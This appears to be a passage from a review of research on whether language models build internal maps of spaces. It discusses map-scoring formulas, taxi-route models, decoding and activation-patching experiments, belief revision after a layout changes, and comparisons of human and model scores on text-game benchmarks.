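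(K/N) × e^(−RMSE/L)

K is the number of objects on the map, and N is the number in the scene. RMSE is the typical distance between an object's place on the map and its true place. L is the typical distance of the objects from the starting point. If the objects are typically 8 cells from the start and the map puts them 2 cells off, the score is e^(−0.25), or 78%. If the map also leaves out 3 of the scene's 12 objects, the score falls to 58%.

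Other scores follow the map step by step. Perception compares the small map with the truth, counting only objects that have just come into view for the first time. Self-tracking compares the player's position according to the map with its real position. Stability checks every object already on the map at each later step, and gives a point if its entry is no worse than it was one step earlier. These are the results for the text version:

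| Score | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final correctness, overall | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Final correctness, positions only | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Perception, positions | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Self-tracking, positions | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| Stability, positions | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Stability, facing directions | 96.7% | 90.8% |

In about a third of the checks, an object's position on the map was less accurate than at the previous step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models overwrite facts they had already got right. This is probably true in some cases, but after a first look an object could often be in any of several cells, so the earlier position may have been a lucky guess. A model that moves a vase from one possible cell to another loses a point if the first was closer, even though the new cell also fits what it has seen. A model that never changed its map would score 100% for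 stability, however wrong the map was. Facing directions, which the text states outright, were much more stable.

Better maps correlated moderately with better answers to the questions about the scene (0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro), so differences in the maps account for about a fifth of the variation in the scores. Part of the correlation arises because one of the nine question types requires the coordinates of every object, which is almost the same task as producing the map.

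When Zhang and colleagues gave the two models the true map, both answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so a map in this format contains nearly everything the questions require. When the models had to write their own map first, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The researchers infer that the map inside the model is better than the one it writes.

Another explanation is that the model may not hold a complete map, and may instead answer each question from the record of the exploration, which is still in its input. Writing a map first would then replace the original clues with guesses at exact positions. Under either explanation, a poor written map is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the layout. An accurate map is better evidence that it does, since a model is very unlikely to place twelve objects correctly by luck, but it shows only that the model can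 produce a map on request, not that it used one to choose its moves.

A written map also can show only one position per object, even when several are still possible. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate test, in which they show the model a floor plan without objects and ask which of the marked points it hasn't seen yet. On a scale that penalises both missed points and false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79% and GPT-5.2 scored 65%. GPT-5.2's lower score fits its tendency to stop exploring early.

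### Checking whether the moves fit together

Vafa and colleagues try to infer a model's map from the moves it allows. For example, a small town might have two parallel streets running from west to east, each with five crossings. The crossings are A1 to E1 on the northern street and A2 to E2 on the southern one. A short cross street joins each northern crossing to the one directly south of it.

From A1, you can go east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes end at B2, so the same continuations are legal after both. For example, you can go east three times from B2. If a model allows three moves east after the first route but only two after the second, it fails at sequence compression, because it is treating one crossing as two.

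The legal moves at B2 and at C2, one block further east, are north, east and west, so a test of the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes the two crossings. But going east three times is legal from B2 and runs off the end of the street from C2. A model that allows it from both places, or from neither, has failed at sequence distinction.

The distinction test measures recall, the share of real differences between two places that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the differences the model draws that are real. The compression test has no real differences to find, so the model passes only if it draws none. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if any of them includes a turn that it gives less than a 1% chance after the other route.

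They applied these tests to models they had trained from scratch on taxi directions for Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with varying traffic, and one from random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns the models predicted were legal. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

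The researchers also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
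| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Changing one turn in a hundred ruined almost a third of the first model's routes. The model had excellent route knowledge but little other knowledge to use once it left the route, like someone who knows the way to work but gets lost when the road is closed. The random-walk model handled the changed turns far better, though it still failed half of the compression tests.

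Vafa and colleagues collected the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 pairs of places and had an algorithm draw the map they implied. The algorithm invented a street only when a route required one. The map still had streets labelled northwest that head east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the model's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real street map.

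### Decoding and intervention

Researchers can test that conclusion by looking inside the network. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers decode this activity by training a small separate program to predict something from it, such as the taxi's current intersection. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. Vafa and colleagues' decoder found the right intersection more than 90% of the time in all three taxi models, including the two that failed after a few detours.

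An intervention changes the activity and checks whether the model's output changes in the way a map would predict. One method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a normal input and on an altered one, then copy part of the normal activity into the altered run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this measure of the effect:

(P_patched − P_altered) / (P_normal − P_altered)

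P is the probability of the correct answer to the normal input. If P is 90% with the normal input, 10% with the altered input and 70% after patching, the copied activity has restored 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 0.75 of the loss. This is evidence that the model uses whatever information the activity contains.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, used both methods on the random-walk taxi model. They averaged the model's activity at each intersection over many rides. By comparing new activity with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

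The researchers then "teleported" the taxi by editing the model's activity. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the pattern for that intersection and add the pattern for one just west of the destination. If the model uses this information to navigate, it should now go east. In 200 tests, the model chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

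So the model had an accurate map and used it, but it sometimes represented its own position wrongly. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the pattern for the true position weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. The pattern for another intersection can then become dominant, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not at its true position. Rides that were long underway but still far from the destination made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. These errors are also less random than the ones Vafa and colleagues added for comparison, which may be why the map drawn from the test looked so much worse.

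Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activity showed the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. The model had trouble with the long rides formed by joining routes and continuations; it hadn't mistaken one place for two. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so either the repair was crude or losing track of its position isn't the model's only problem.

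The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in one and 17% in the other. The earlier decoder had done much better on these models, which shows how much a decoding result can depend on the decoder. But teleportation rarely worked on these models either.

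### How training shapes the map

The taxi models learned a single city over millions of rides, whereas a player in a text game has to learn a new place from one text. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on this harder task. Every training text described a different 4×4 grid, with random two-letter names for the places. One model learned to predict the next steps of random walks. Another was given a walk that visited every place once, then had to produce the shortest path between two of them. A third was a copy of the second, trained further with random walks as its input.

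After two or three steps, the exploration-trained model always chose a legal move, apparently because it tended to go back the way it had come, which requires no map. At around eleven steps this tendency had weakened, and accuracy had fallen to 71%. Beyond thirty steps the tendency was almost gone, but accuracy rose above 96%, which probably did require a map.

Decoding supports this, since a simple decoder could account for 93% of the variation in the places' coordinates by the eighth of the model's twelve layers. The researchers then erased the activity for all earlier direction words and asked the model to complete a loop, such as going north, west, south and east to return to the start. With loops of four or more steps, erasing the activity in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. Erasing it from the eighth layer on made no difference, so the model had already combined the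 moves into a position by then.

The path-trained models had no such turning point and depended on the direction words throughout. But in this test they were finding shortest paths while the other model was completing loops, so the different tasks may explain some of the contrast. Their behaviour also suggests a narrower method. The original path-trained model was perfect on the kind of problem it had practised, but solved only 3.6% of problems that required going straight across a 5×5 grid.

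In both sets of experiments, training on random walks led to better maps than training on shortest paths. A likely reason is that a random walk reaches the same place from many directions, so a model predicts better if it recognises that place each time. The training goal matters as well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a taxi model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. It scored 0.71 on compression, the best score among the four training methods compared.

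### General language models

Experiments on general models have given less clear results. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, move a player towards a goal on a 5×5 grid. The text always showed where both were, in one of six formats, including coordinates, drawings made of characters, and prose. Martorell could decode both positions from every layer of the model in every format. This is limited evidence of an internal map, since the text already gave the positions and a decoder trained on one format mostly failed on the others.

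Martorell found 286 units (single points in the network) whose activity was linked to correct moves in all six formats. These looked like the best candidates for an abstract sense of space, but silencing them lowered the success rate only from 59% to 55%. Silencing the units that tracked the player's position in every format didn't lower it at all. The model evidently didn't need either group for this task. It may still have had a map spread over many other units, but the experiment couldn't show this, because the units linked to correct moves in the coordinate format made up about 60% of the network, and without them the model could no longer give coherent answers.

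*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a clearer effect. Removing the internal features most important for spatial tasks reduced accuracy on orientation questions by 29%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. Replacing the activity for one spatial state with that for another also shifted the model's answers towards the second state.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded whole maps from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from 2025. The maps were about 70% accurate, and showed roughly where the player and the goal were but showed walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which could mean the model was navigating sensibly by a blurred map. But shifting the goal by a cell or two will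 often make a wrong move right, so this figure needs to be compared with the figure for maps blurred at random. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map.

The interventions were inconclusive too. Patching a single layer just before the model began to reason did not change its moves. Patching every layer at once, including at the words that describe the grid, did change them, but replacing all the activity for a description is much like giving the model a different description.

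In these grid tests, the model could see the whole layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a game in which the player has to infer the layout. The models read a random walk through a grid in which each place was an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing". As the walk went on, the models' internal activity for neighbouring words became more alike, until it reflected the grid. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "go two places down", without stating it, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

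Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters mostly failed, getting about 40% correct at best on this rule. When the text stated each word's coordinates, some of them scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the layout inside these models "inert" because it is present in the models' activity but they can't use it. A model like this would do badly in a navigation game even though a decoder could find the map.

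General models may also store a layout as separate links and combine them only when a question requires it. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found this in 11 open models that answered questions about relationships, such as who is whose grandmother. In one experiment, the model read that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. The researchers replaced the model's activity at the first mention of Beth with its activity for "Eve" from a text about another family, in which Eve's mother is Daisy. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the family structure was separate from the names in it.

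If models store places in the same way, they hold something like the cognitive graph that Warren and colleagues propose for people. But Qin and colleagues used texts with only three people and two stated relationships, where a shared coordinate system would have helped little. A house with nine rooms might give a different result.

### From small models to large ones

The small trained models show that learning to predict the next step can be enough to produce a map, and that the choice of training routes affects the map's quality. Researchers know all the data these models were trained on and can compare every internal pattern with the true layout. These results don't prove that a large general model forms such a map when it plays a game. Its training data includes street directions, maps, stories and computer code, and nobody chose that mixture to encourage internal maps.

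Large models can also write out their reasoning before they move, so the map may be partly in that text. Maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B were about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, while its next move became easier to decode. A decoder applied just before the move could therefore miss a map that the model had already used. Outside researchers can't examine the internal activity of the strongest players, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, because these models are closed. They can study only the maps these models write and how the models behave.

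Researchers could use the example house to test an open model directly. After a ghost warning in B1, a second warning in C2 means the ghost is in B2, while silence in C2 means it is in A1. Researchers could run the model on both versions, then copy its internal activity from the silent version into the version with the second warning, at a point after the last message. If the model navigates by a map of the house, it should then avoid A1 and walk into B2.

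## Adapting when the environment changes

A player can work out a hidden layout correctly and still lose if the layout then changes. To recover, the player has to notice the change, then discard the beliefs it has made false while keeping the rest, a step called belief revision. The player then has to replan, because a safe route may have become deadly and a forbidden one may have opened up.

Noticing a change, updating only what it affects, and acting on the update are separate skills. If your usual train leaves from a different platform today, you might miss the sign. You might see it but stop trusting the whole timetable, including the departure time, which hasn't changed. Or you might know the new platform and walk to the old one out of habit. You miss the train in each case, so someone who only counts missed trains can't tell which skill failed.

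### When the ghost moves

In the example house, the player has learned that the ghost is in B2 and has just picked up the key in A3. Suppose the game now announces that the ghost has moved to a room next to B2. The player immediately gets the current clue for A3, and then gets each room's current clue whenever they enter it.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | | exit |
| 2 | | ghost's old room | |
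| 3 | player with key | | |

From B2, the ghost could have moved to A2, B1, B3 or C2. If these are equally likely, the player's uncertainty rises from 0 to 2 bits. A ghost in A2 or B3 would now be next to the player and cause a warning. There is no warning, so the ghost is in B1 or C2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

A3 was silent before the move as well, because B2 is diagonal to it, but that silence ruled nothing out.

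B1 and C2 are the only rooms next to the exit, so the player has to find out which one has the ghost. B3 and C3 are safe to enter, and C3 is next to C2 but not to B1. If C3 is silent, the ghost is in B1, and the player can reach the exit through C2. The trip from A3 takes four moves.

If C3 has a warning, the ghost is in C2. The shortest way home is then through B3, B2, B1 and C1, which takes six moves in total and passes through B2, the room that used to be fatal. A player might know that the ghost is in C2 and still avoid B2 out of habit. Going round through A3, A2 and A1 instead would get them out in eight moves. A test that only counted escapes would miss this mistake, but with a limit of six moves the player would lose.

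Asking the player "Which rooms could the ghost be in?" just after the silence in A3 can show how well they have revised their beliefs. The correct answer is B1 or C2. A player who answers B2 has kept the outdated belief. One who answers A1, B1, B2, C2 or C3 has used the new clue correctly but discarded too much, forgetting where the ghost was before. That earlier location still matters because the ghost moved only one room.

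The change is easy to notice here because the game announces the move. Without an announcement, the player would still expect no warning in A3. The first sign of the change comes in B3, where there is no warning even though a ghost in B2 would cause one. This is easy to overlook because a missing warning looks like good news. If the ghost is in C2, the warning in C3 can still alert a player who missed the first sign. If it is in B1, the same player walks home through C2 and may never realise that anything happened, so escaping from that house is no evidence that the player noticed the change.

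The designer also has to choose the ghost's move carefully. If the ghost moves at random, half the time it ends up in A2 or B3, the only two rooms next to the player. The player then gets a warning in A3 and has to guess which of the two rooms the ghost is in, so even a perfect player would get home only 75% of the time.

### How people revise a layout

*Cognitive and Neuronal Correlates of Spatial Belief Revision* (Nejašmić, 2015) distinguishes revision from updating, which means adding new information that doesn't conflict with existing beliefs. Finding the key in A3 calls for an update, while learning that the ghost has left B2 calls for a revision. The dissertation includes two experiments on how people revise a simple layout, which Knauff, Bucher and colleagues published in 2013.

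In the first, students read two sentences, such as "The apple is to the left of the peach" and "The peach is to the left of the kiwi", which together give the order apple, peach, kiwi. Then they read a third sentence, which the researchers had told them to accept as true: "The apple is to the right of the kiwi." One of the first two sentences must therefore be false, but logic alone can't determine which. Dropping the first gives the order peach, kiwi, apple, and dropping the second gives kiwi, apple, peach.

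The 23 students noticed about 90% of the contradictions. In 87% of those cases, they chose the order in which the apple had moved. In the second experiment, another 22 students rearranged coloured wooden blocks on a table and made the equivalent choice 93% of the time.

Knauff and colleagues explain this by the roles of the two objects in the third sentence, which locates the apple in relation to the kiwi. The kiwi is the landmark, and people tend to leave the landmark where it is and move the other object. Word order doesn't explain the result. Some of the sentences about blocks had the form "To the right of yellow is red", and the students moved the first block mentioned only 51% of the time. So if the third sentence were "The kiwi is to the left of the apple", most people would presumably move the kiwi, although it describes the same arrangement.

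People also seem to edit their existing mental layout instead of building a new one from the sentences. Bucher, Krumnack and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive processes underlying spatial belief revision*, tested whether people undo their most recent step by moving the object they added last, and found that they rarely do. In 88% of cases, students moved the object whose position the new sentence gave. This took them 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds when they moved the last object added. This fits Taylor and Tversky's finding that readers store a model of a place as well as some of the wording.

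This habit would help people in a haunted house where the rooms are landmarks and only the ghost moves, but it would be less useful if a room moved. People don't always follow it. Knauff and colleagues mention later experiments in which people avoided moving large, heavy objects even when the wording favoured moving them.

The experiments are a limited guide to how people would cope with a moving ghost. They used only three objects, always in a row, and students in the first experiment were asked directly whether the new sentence fitted the old ones. In the wormhole maze, where people weren't asked about inconsistencies, almost nobody noticed that objects had shifted. The students were also correcting a false description, whereas the clues about the ghost were true when the player read them. A player who treats those clues as mistakes loses the information that the ghost started in B2.

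Still, the sentences would make a good test of whether language models are human-like. Both answers are equally logical, so a model can't score better than people by choosing one of them, but its preference may or may not match theirs.

### Four changed objects

Zhang and colleagues tested how models adapt to changes in a larger space, using the three rooms and twelve objects of *Theory of Space*. After GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had explored a scene, the researchers moved or turned four objects. The models kept the record of their first exploration and had to explore again to find what had changed.

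The table includes scores from the models' first maps, before anything changed. The scores for identifying changes penalise both missed changes and false alarms.

| Score | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved objects identified | 98.4% | 98.8% | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| Turned objects identified | 97.9% | 98.7% | 14.3% | 23.9% |
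| Positions, first map | 75.1% | 75.5% | 42.0% | 62.5% |
| Positions, changed objects | 69.7% | 72.9% | 42.9% | 63.1% |
| Facing directions, first map | 91.0% | 92.5% | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Facing directions, changed objects | 89.5% | 91.8% | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| Position inertia | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Facing inertia | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |

In text, both models found nearly every change. On average, they took seven or eight steps and stopped less than one step after seeing the last changed object. GPT-5.2, which often stopped too early when it first explored, evidently did much better when it knew what it was looking for. But because finding the changes was the task, the experiment doesn't test whether a model notices a change while doing another task.

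Most of the models' error in placing changed objects seems to come from turning descriptions like "front-left, near" into exact coordinates, which is hard whether or not an object has moved. The positions they gave for these objects were 70 to 73% correct, but their first maps, made before anything changed, scored only about 75%. The comparison is rough because the later score covers only the changed objects, but it suggests that failure to discard old positions was not the main problem.

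The results with images look worse but follow the same pattern. After the change, the models placed objects about as well as they had at first and were only slightly worse at judging which way the objects faced. They had been bad at judging direction from the beginning. GPT-5.2's first maps scored 20.2%, while guessing among the four possible directions would score about 25%.

This makes the high inertia for facing directions hard to interpret. Belief inertia is the tendency of a revised belief to stay close to the outdated one despite new evidence. For a turned object, Zhang and colleagues only check whether the model gives the same direction as before, and GPT-5.2 did so 68.9% of the time with images. They conclude that the model failed to overwrite its old belief. But a model that couldn't see which way a chair was facing, and always wrote "north", would score 100% even if it had no earlier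 belief to overwrite. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show the second exploration to a copy of the model that had never seen the first. If the copy gave the same wrong directions, the problem would be its vision.

### The formula for position inertia

For moved objects, the score depends on where the remaining error points:

inertia = cos θ × e^(−d²/(2σ²))

θ is the angle between two arrows drawn from the object's true new position, one to where the model used to believe the object was and one to where it believes the object is now. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second factor shrinks as the distance d between the old and new believed positions grows. In this factor, σ is the model's typical error in placing unchanged objects when it sees them again.

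Suppose a lamp moves four cells east, and the model had its old position exactly right. The model's typical error, σ, is two cells. The table shows the inertia for several revised beliefs about the lamp's position, with values multiplied by 100 to match the scale of the published scores.

| Where the model now puts the lamp | cos θ | Second factor | Inertia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In its old place | 1 | 1 | 100 |
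| One cell east of its old place | 1 | 0.88 | 88 |
| Two cells east (two cells short) | 1 | 0.61 | 61 |
| Two cells north of its true place | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Six cells east (two cells too far) | −1 | 0.01 | −1 |

A model that puts the lamp exactly where it now is also scores 0, because there is no error left to point anywhere.

The average inertia can be well above 0 even when the model's errors aren't biased towards the old position, although Zhang and colleagues write that it should then be about 0. Suppose that, in the lamp example, the model is always two cells off and is equally likely to be off to the north, south, east or west. Its errors have no bias, but its average inertia is (61 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 15. The positive and negative scores don't cancel out because the second factor gives much more weight to errors near the old position. If the lamp had moved eight cells instead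 of four, the average would have been only 0.3.

The text scores of 12.5 and 5.7 may therefore show no inertia, if many objects moved only a short way compared with the models' usual errors. The score of 12.5 could also mean that GPT-5.2 left one moved object in eight exactly where it had been and placed the others without bias. GPT-5.2's score of 34.7 with images is harder to explain by unbiased errors, since the average for the unbiased model in this example never goes above about 22, however far the lamp moves. Simulating unbiased errors for the same objects and moves would show how much higher the models score.

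### A room that turns

In James's ten-room text adventure, the player changes the map by turning a crank, which rotates a circular chamber two rooms away. The chamber has only two openings, so rotating it connects some of the surrounding rooms and cuts off others. The player hears grinding through the walls and sees a diagram by the crank, with green and red markers for north, east, south and west. The player can easily tell from the noise that something has changed, but has to go and look to find out what.

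The player also needs a rule for which doors are open at each position of the crank, and has to use it several times to finish the game. If they find that the foyer's north door has opened and only change "closed" to "open" on their map, the map will be wrong again once they turn the crank far enough.

James has tried the game on a series of models since April 2026, and has written about the results as they came in.

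| Date of post | Model | Runs reported | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | Several, up to Claude Opus 4.8 | Number not given | None understood the chamber, though some got through by luck |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | Explained the chamber correctly but didn't record how it worked |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | Recorded that the crank had opened the door |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 | Worked out the chamber twice but never finished the game |
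| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Finished the game |

In June, James described several kinds of failure. Some models treated the crank as controlling the diagram itself, or the exits of the room they were in. They seldom turned the crank and then walked around to look for effects. When they did find a change, they had great difficulty connecting it with the crank. The last is a failure of revision, since the model has detected the change.

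Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the run that James described in July. On turn 18, it came back to the foyer, found that a doorway that had been closed was now open, and wrote, "This contradicts my model significantly." A turn later, it worked out that the crank controlled the circular room, but it didn't add this to the diagram of causes that the harness keeps for later turns. Claude Fable 5 did, and noted as evidence that the door had been closed at two other crank positions. Without this record, a model would have to find its earlier explanation in the log or work it out again the next time it needed the crank.

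James reports in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* that during its successful August game, Opus 5 also made several failed attempts at other puzzles. In one, it had to focus a lantern's light on a panel with a magnifying glass. It guessed wrong three times about how to do this, and it almost left the lantern behind after putting it down.

The order of these results suggests rapid progress over the summer, but they are one person's informal tests, and the harness changed along with the models. James altered it so that Fable 5 could make more use of its own reasoning, and again just before Opus 5 succeeded, but didn't report retesting the earlier models with the final version. Sonnet 4.6's correct explanation also doesn't fit well with the June conclusion that no model could reliably connect the crank with its effects, so results probably varied a lot between runs. James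 called the July comparison "very thin" and said that more runs would cost too much.

The models made too few attempts to be ranked. Fable 5 succeeded in two of three attempts at the chamber, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 94%, using the same kind of 95% interval as for *Haunted House*. One success in one attempt is consistent with any rate from 21% up. The results include no human scores, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the game is private. The safest conclusion is that by August 2026, a model with a lot of help from its harness could track a map whose connections changed during play.

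### Other games that change during play

Several other tests from 2026 involve a change partway through, though none of them measures all three skills separately in a hidden place.

The closest test is a grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026). The player reads a text description of the 5×5 area around them and has to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. Dangerous cells can spread at every step. Every 25 steps, the "weather" may change, which affects how reliably moves work and how quickly energy runs out. Every 50 steps, the game can teleport the player to a marked cell. After 100 steps, the player's moves become less reliable or looking around uses more energy.

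| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are the shares of games won, with 50 games for each model and grid size, so most of the differences between the first four models could be luck. The scores are also weak evidence of how well the models adapt to change. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many of them ended before the weather first changed. GPT-5.2's wins took 35 steps on average, which is too few for a teleport to happen.

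Other difficulties were present from the start. The game could misreport up to a fifth of the cells in view, and moves sometimes failed at random. Most maps begin with only two pieces of the key in plain sight, and the third has to come from a cell whose contents depend partly on chance, so even a perfect player would probably lose some games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested one difficulty at a time, which is the right approach, but they ran only five games per condition, so a single win changes the score by 20 points. Events such as a change in the weather appear in the game's log, so a model doesn't always have to detect them on its own.

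Replanning can also be tested almost on its own. *Where It Breaks* (2026) uses a text version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of pellets while avoiding moving ghosts. Every turn, the player gets an updated description of the maze, including positions and available exits, so it doesn't have to infer where the ghosts have gone. A model that did well in this game but badly with a hidden moving ghost would probably have trouble with noticing or revising rather than planning.

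The best recent evidence on whether models notice a change comes from a test unrelated to places. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), by Wang, Lai and colleagues, the model reads cases from fields such as healthcare or finance and chooses how strongly to intervene in each one. A hidden rule determines which facts about a case matter. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One relevant fact stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. The model can test made-up cases at any time and gets feedback on how well its choices worked.

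Wang, Lai and colleagues asked the models about the rule before and after it changed, and scored how well the differences between their answers matched the actual change. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7%, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 44.5%. These scores also depend on how well a model understood the original rule, because a model that had misunderstood it could detect a change but fail to identify it. When the rule stayed the same, the models' decisions improved by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek's improved by 14.7 points, and GPT-6 Sol's barely changed.

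Rechecking old facts was not enough. After the change, DeepSeek repeated about 16 of its earlier tests on average and Gemini about 10, but Gemini recognised more of what had changed. In the haunted house, going back to B3 helps only if the player remembers the warning that used to be there and asks why it has gone.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar problem in models that type commands into a computer. The researchers took tasks the models could already do and changed something the successful method relied on, such as where a resource was or how a tool behaved. The tasks were still solvable, but the models did substantially worse. They often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause or change their approach, much as James's earlier models found an open door and didn't connect it with the crank.

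## Comparing people and models fairly

Few of the tests so far gave people and models the same task under the same conditions. The human score in *Theory of Space* came from three people, for example, and the people in the MentalMap pilot couldn't take notes. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Firestone's distinction between performance, how well a player does on a test, and competence, what the player is able to do. Someone who knows the way home can still perform badly by misreading a street sign. A test that causes such mistakes only in people or only in models can create or hide a gap between the two.

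Learn2Play Bench, a set of 20 text games published by Li and colleagues in October 2026, illustrates how much the conditions matter. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface as the models. Everyone played five rounds of each of the 15 normal games and ten rounds of each of the five hard ones, and could use what they learned in earlier rounds. A score of 100 is the best result the researchers could prove or estimate, and the hard games count three times as much in the averages.

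### The games that need a map

Most of the 20 games are about hidden rules, such as which actions please a boss. Only two depend mainly on layout. In Dungeon, the player explores 20 rooms with a torch that burns down with every move, and has to find a key, use it to reach a treasure in another room, and get out. In Castaway, the player collects raft parts on an island with seven places. Layout matters somewhat in three other games. RedEye takes place in six parts of a ship, Haunted Inn has rules about who can stay in neighbouring rooms, and in Plague a disease spreads between people standing in a line.

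The table shows the average score over all rounds and the peak, which is the score in a player's best round. The model figures are averages of three separate runs. For individual games, Li and colleagues give only the best human record.

| Player | Dungeon, peak | Dungeon, all rounds | Castaway, peak | Castaway, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human record | 100 | 67.8 | 100 | 54.8 |
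| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 96.9 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 87.0 | 71.1 | 100 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 100 | 94.1 | 99.4 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 98.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier rounds | 29.0 | 10.1 | 39.3 | 22.5 |

With a good harness, the leading models did about as well on these two games as the best student. The same model could do very badly in a different setup. Claude Opus 5 scored 29 in Dungeon when it kept no memory of earlier rounds, and 100 when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming.

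A player can get a high score in this game without a complete map. The dungeon is the same in every round, so a player who finds one good route to the treasure and out can repeat it. Li and colleagues searched the models' records for evidence of what the models had learned, and none of the records listed all the connections between the 20 rooms.

### Which people

Li and colleagues base the human lead they report on a peak of 84.3. This is the average of the best human record in each game, not one player's score, and up to 20 different people may have contributed to it.

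| Group or model | Peak | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |

The best three people in each game beat GPT-6 Astra but not Claude Opus 5.5, so people are ahead of both models only when their best records are used. The average participant, whose score appears only in an appendix, did worse than all 31 combinations of model and harness except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, which scored 34.0.

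The best record also depends on how many people took part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people will usually be about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Here the best record is 84.3 and the average is 43.6, a difference of 40.7 points, so one standard deviation is roughly 21 points. With ten students per game, the best record would have been about 75, slightly below both models. This is a rough estimate, since the scores have a ceiling and probably don't follow a bell curve exactly, but it shows that recruiting fewer students could easily have reversed the result.

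The models didn't get the same advantage, because their scores are averages over three runs, not the best of 25. The highest of three numbers is always at least s/√3 above their average, where s is their standard deviation. From the published results for each game, we can therefore calculate that picking the best of three runs in each game would have given Claude Opus 5.5 a score of at least 83.9, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at least 86.9. Both would have matched or beaten the best of 21 to 30 people.

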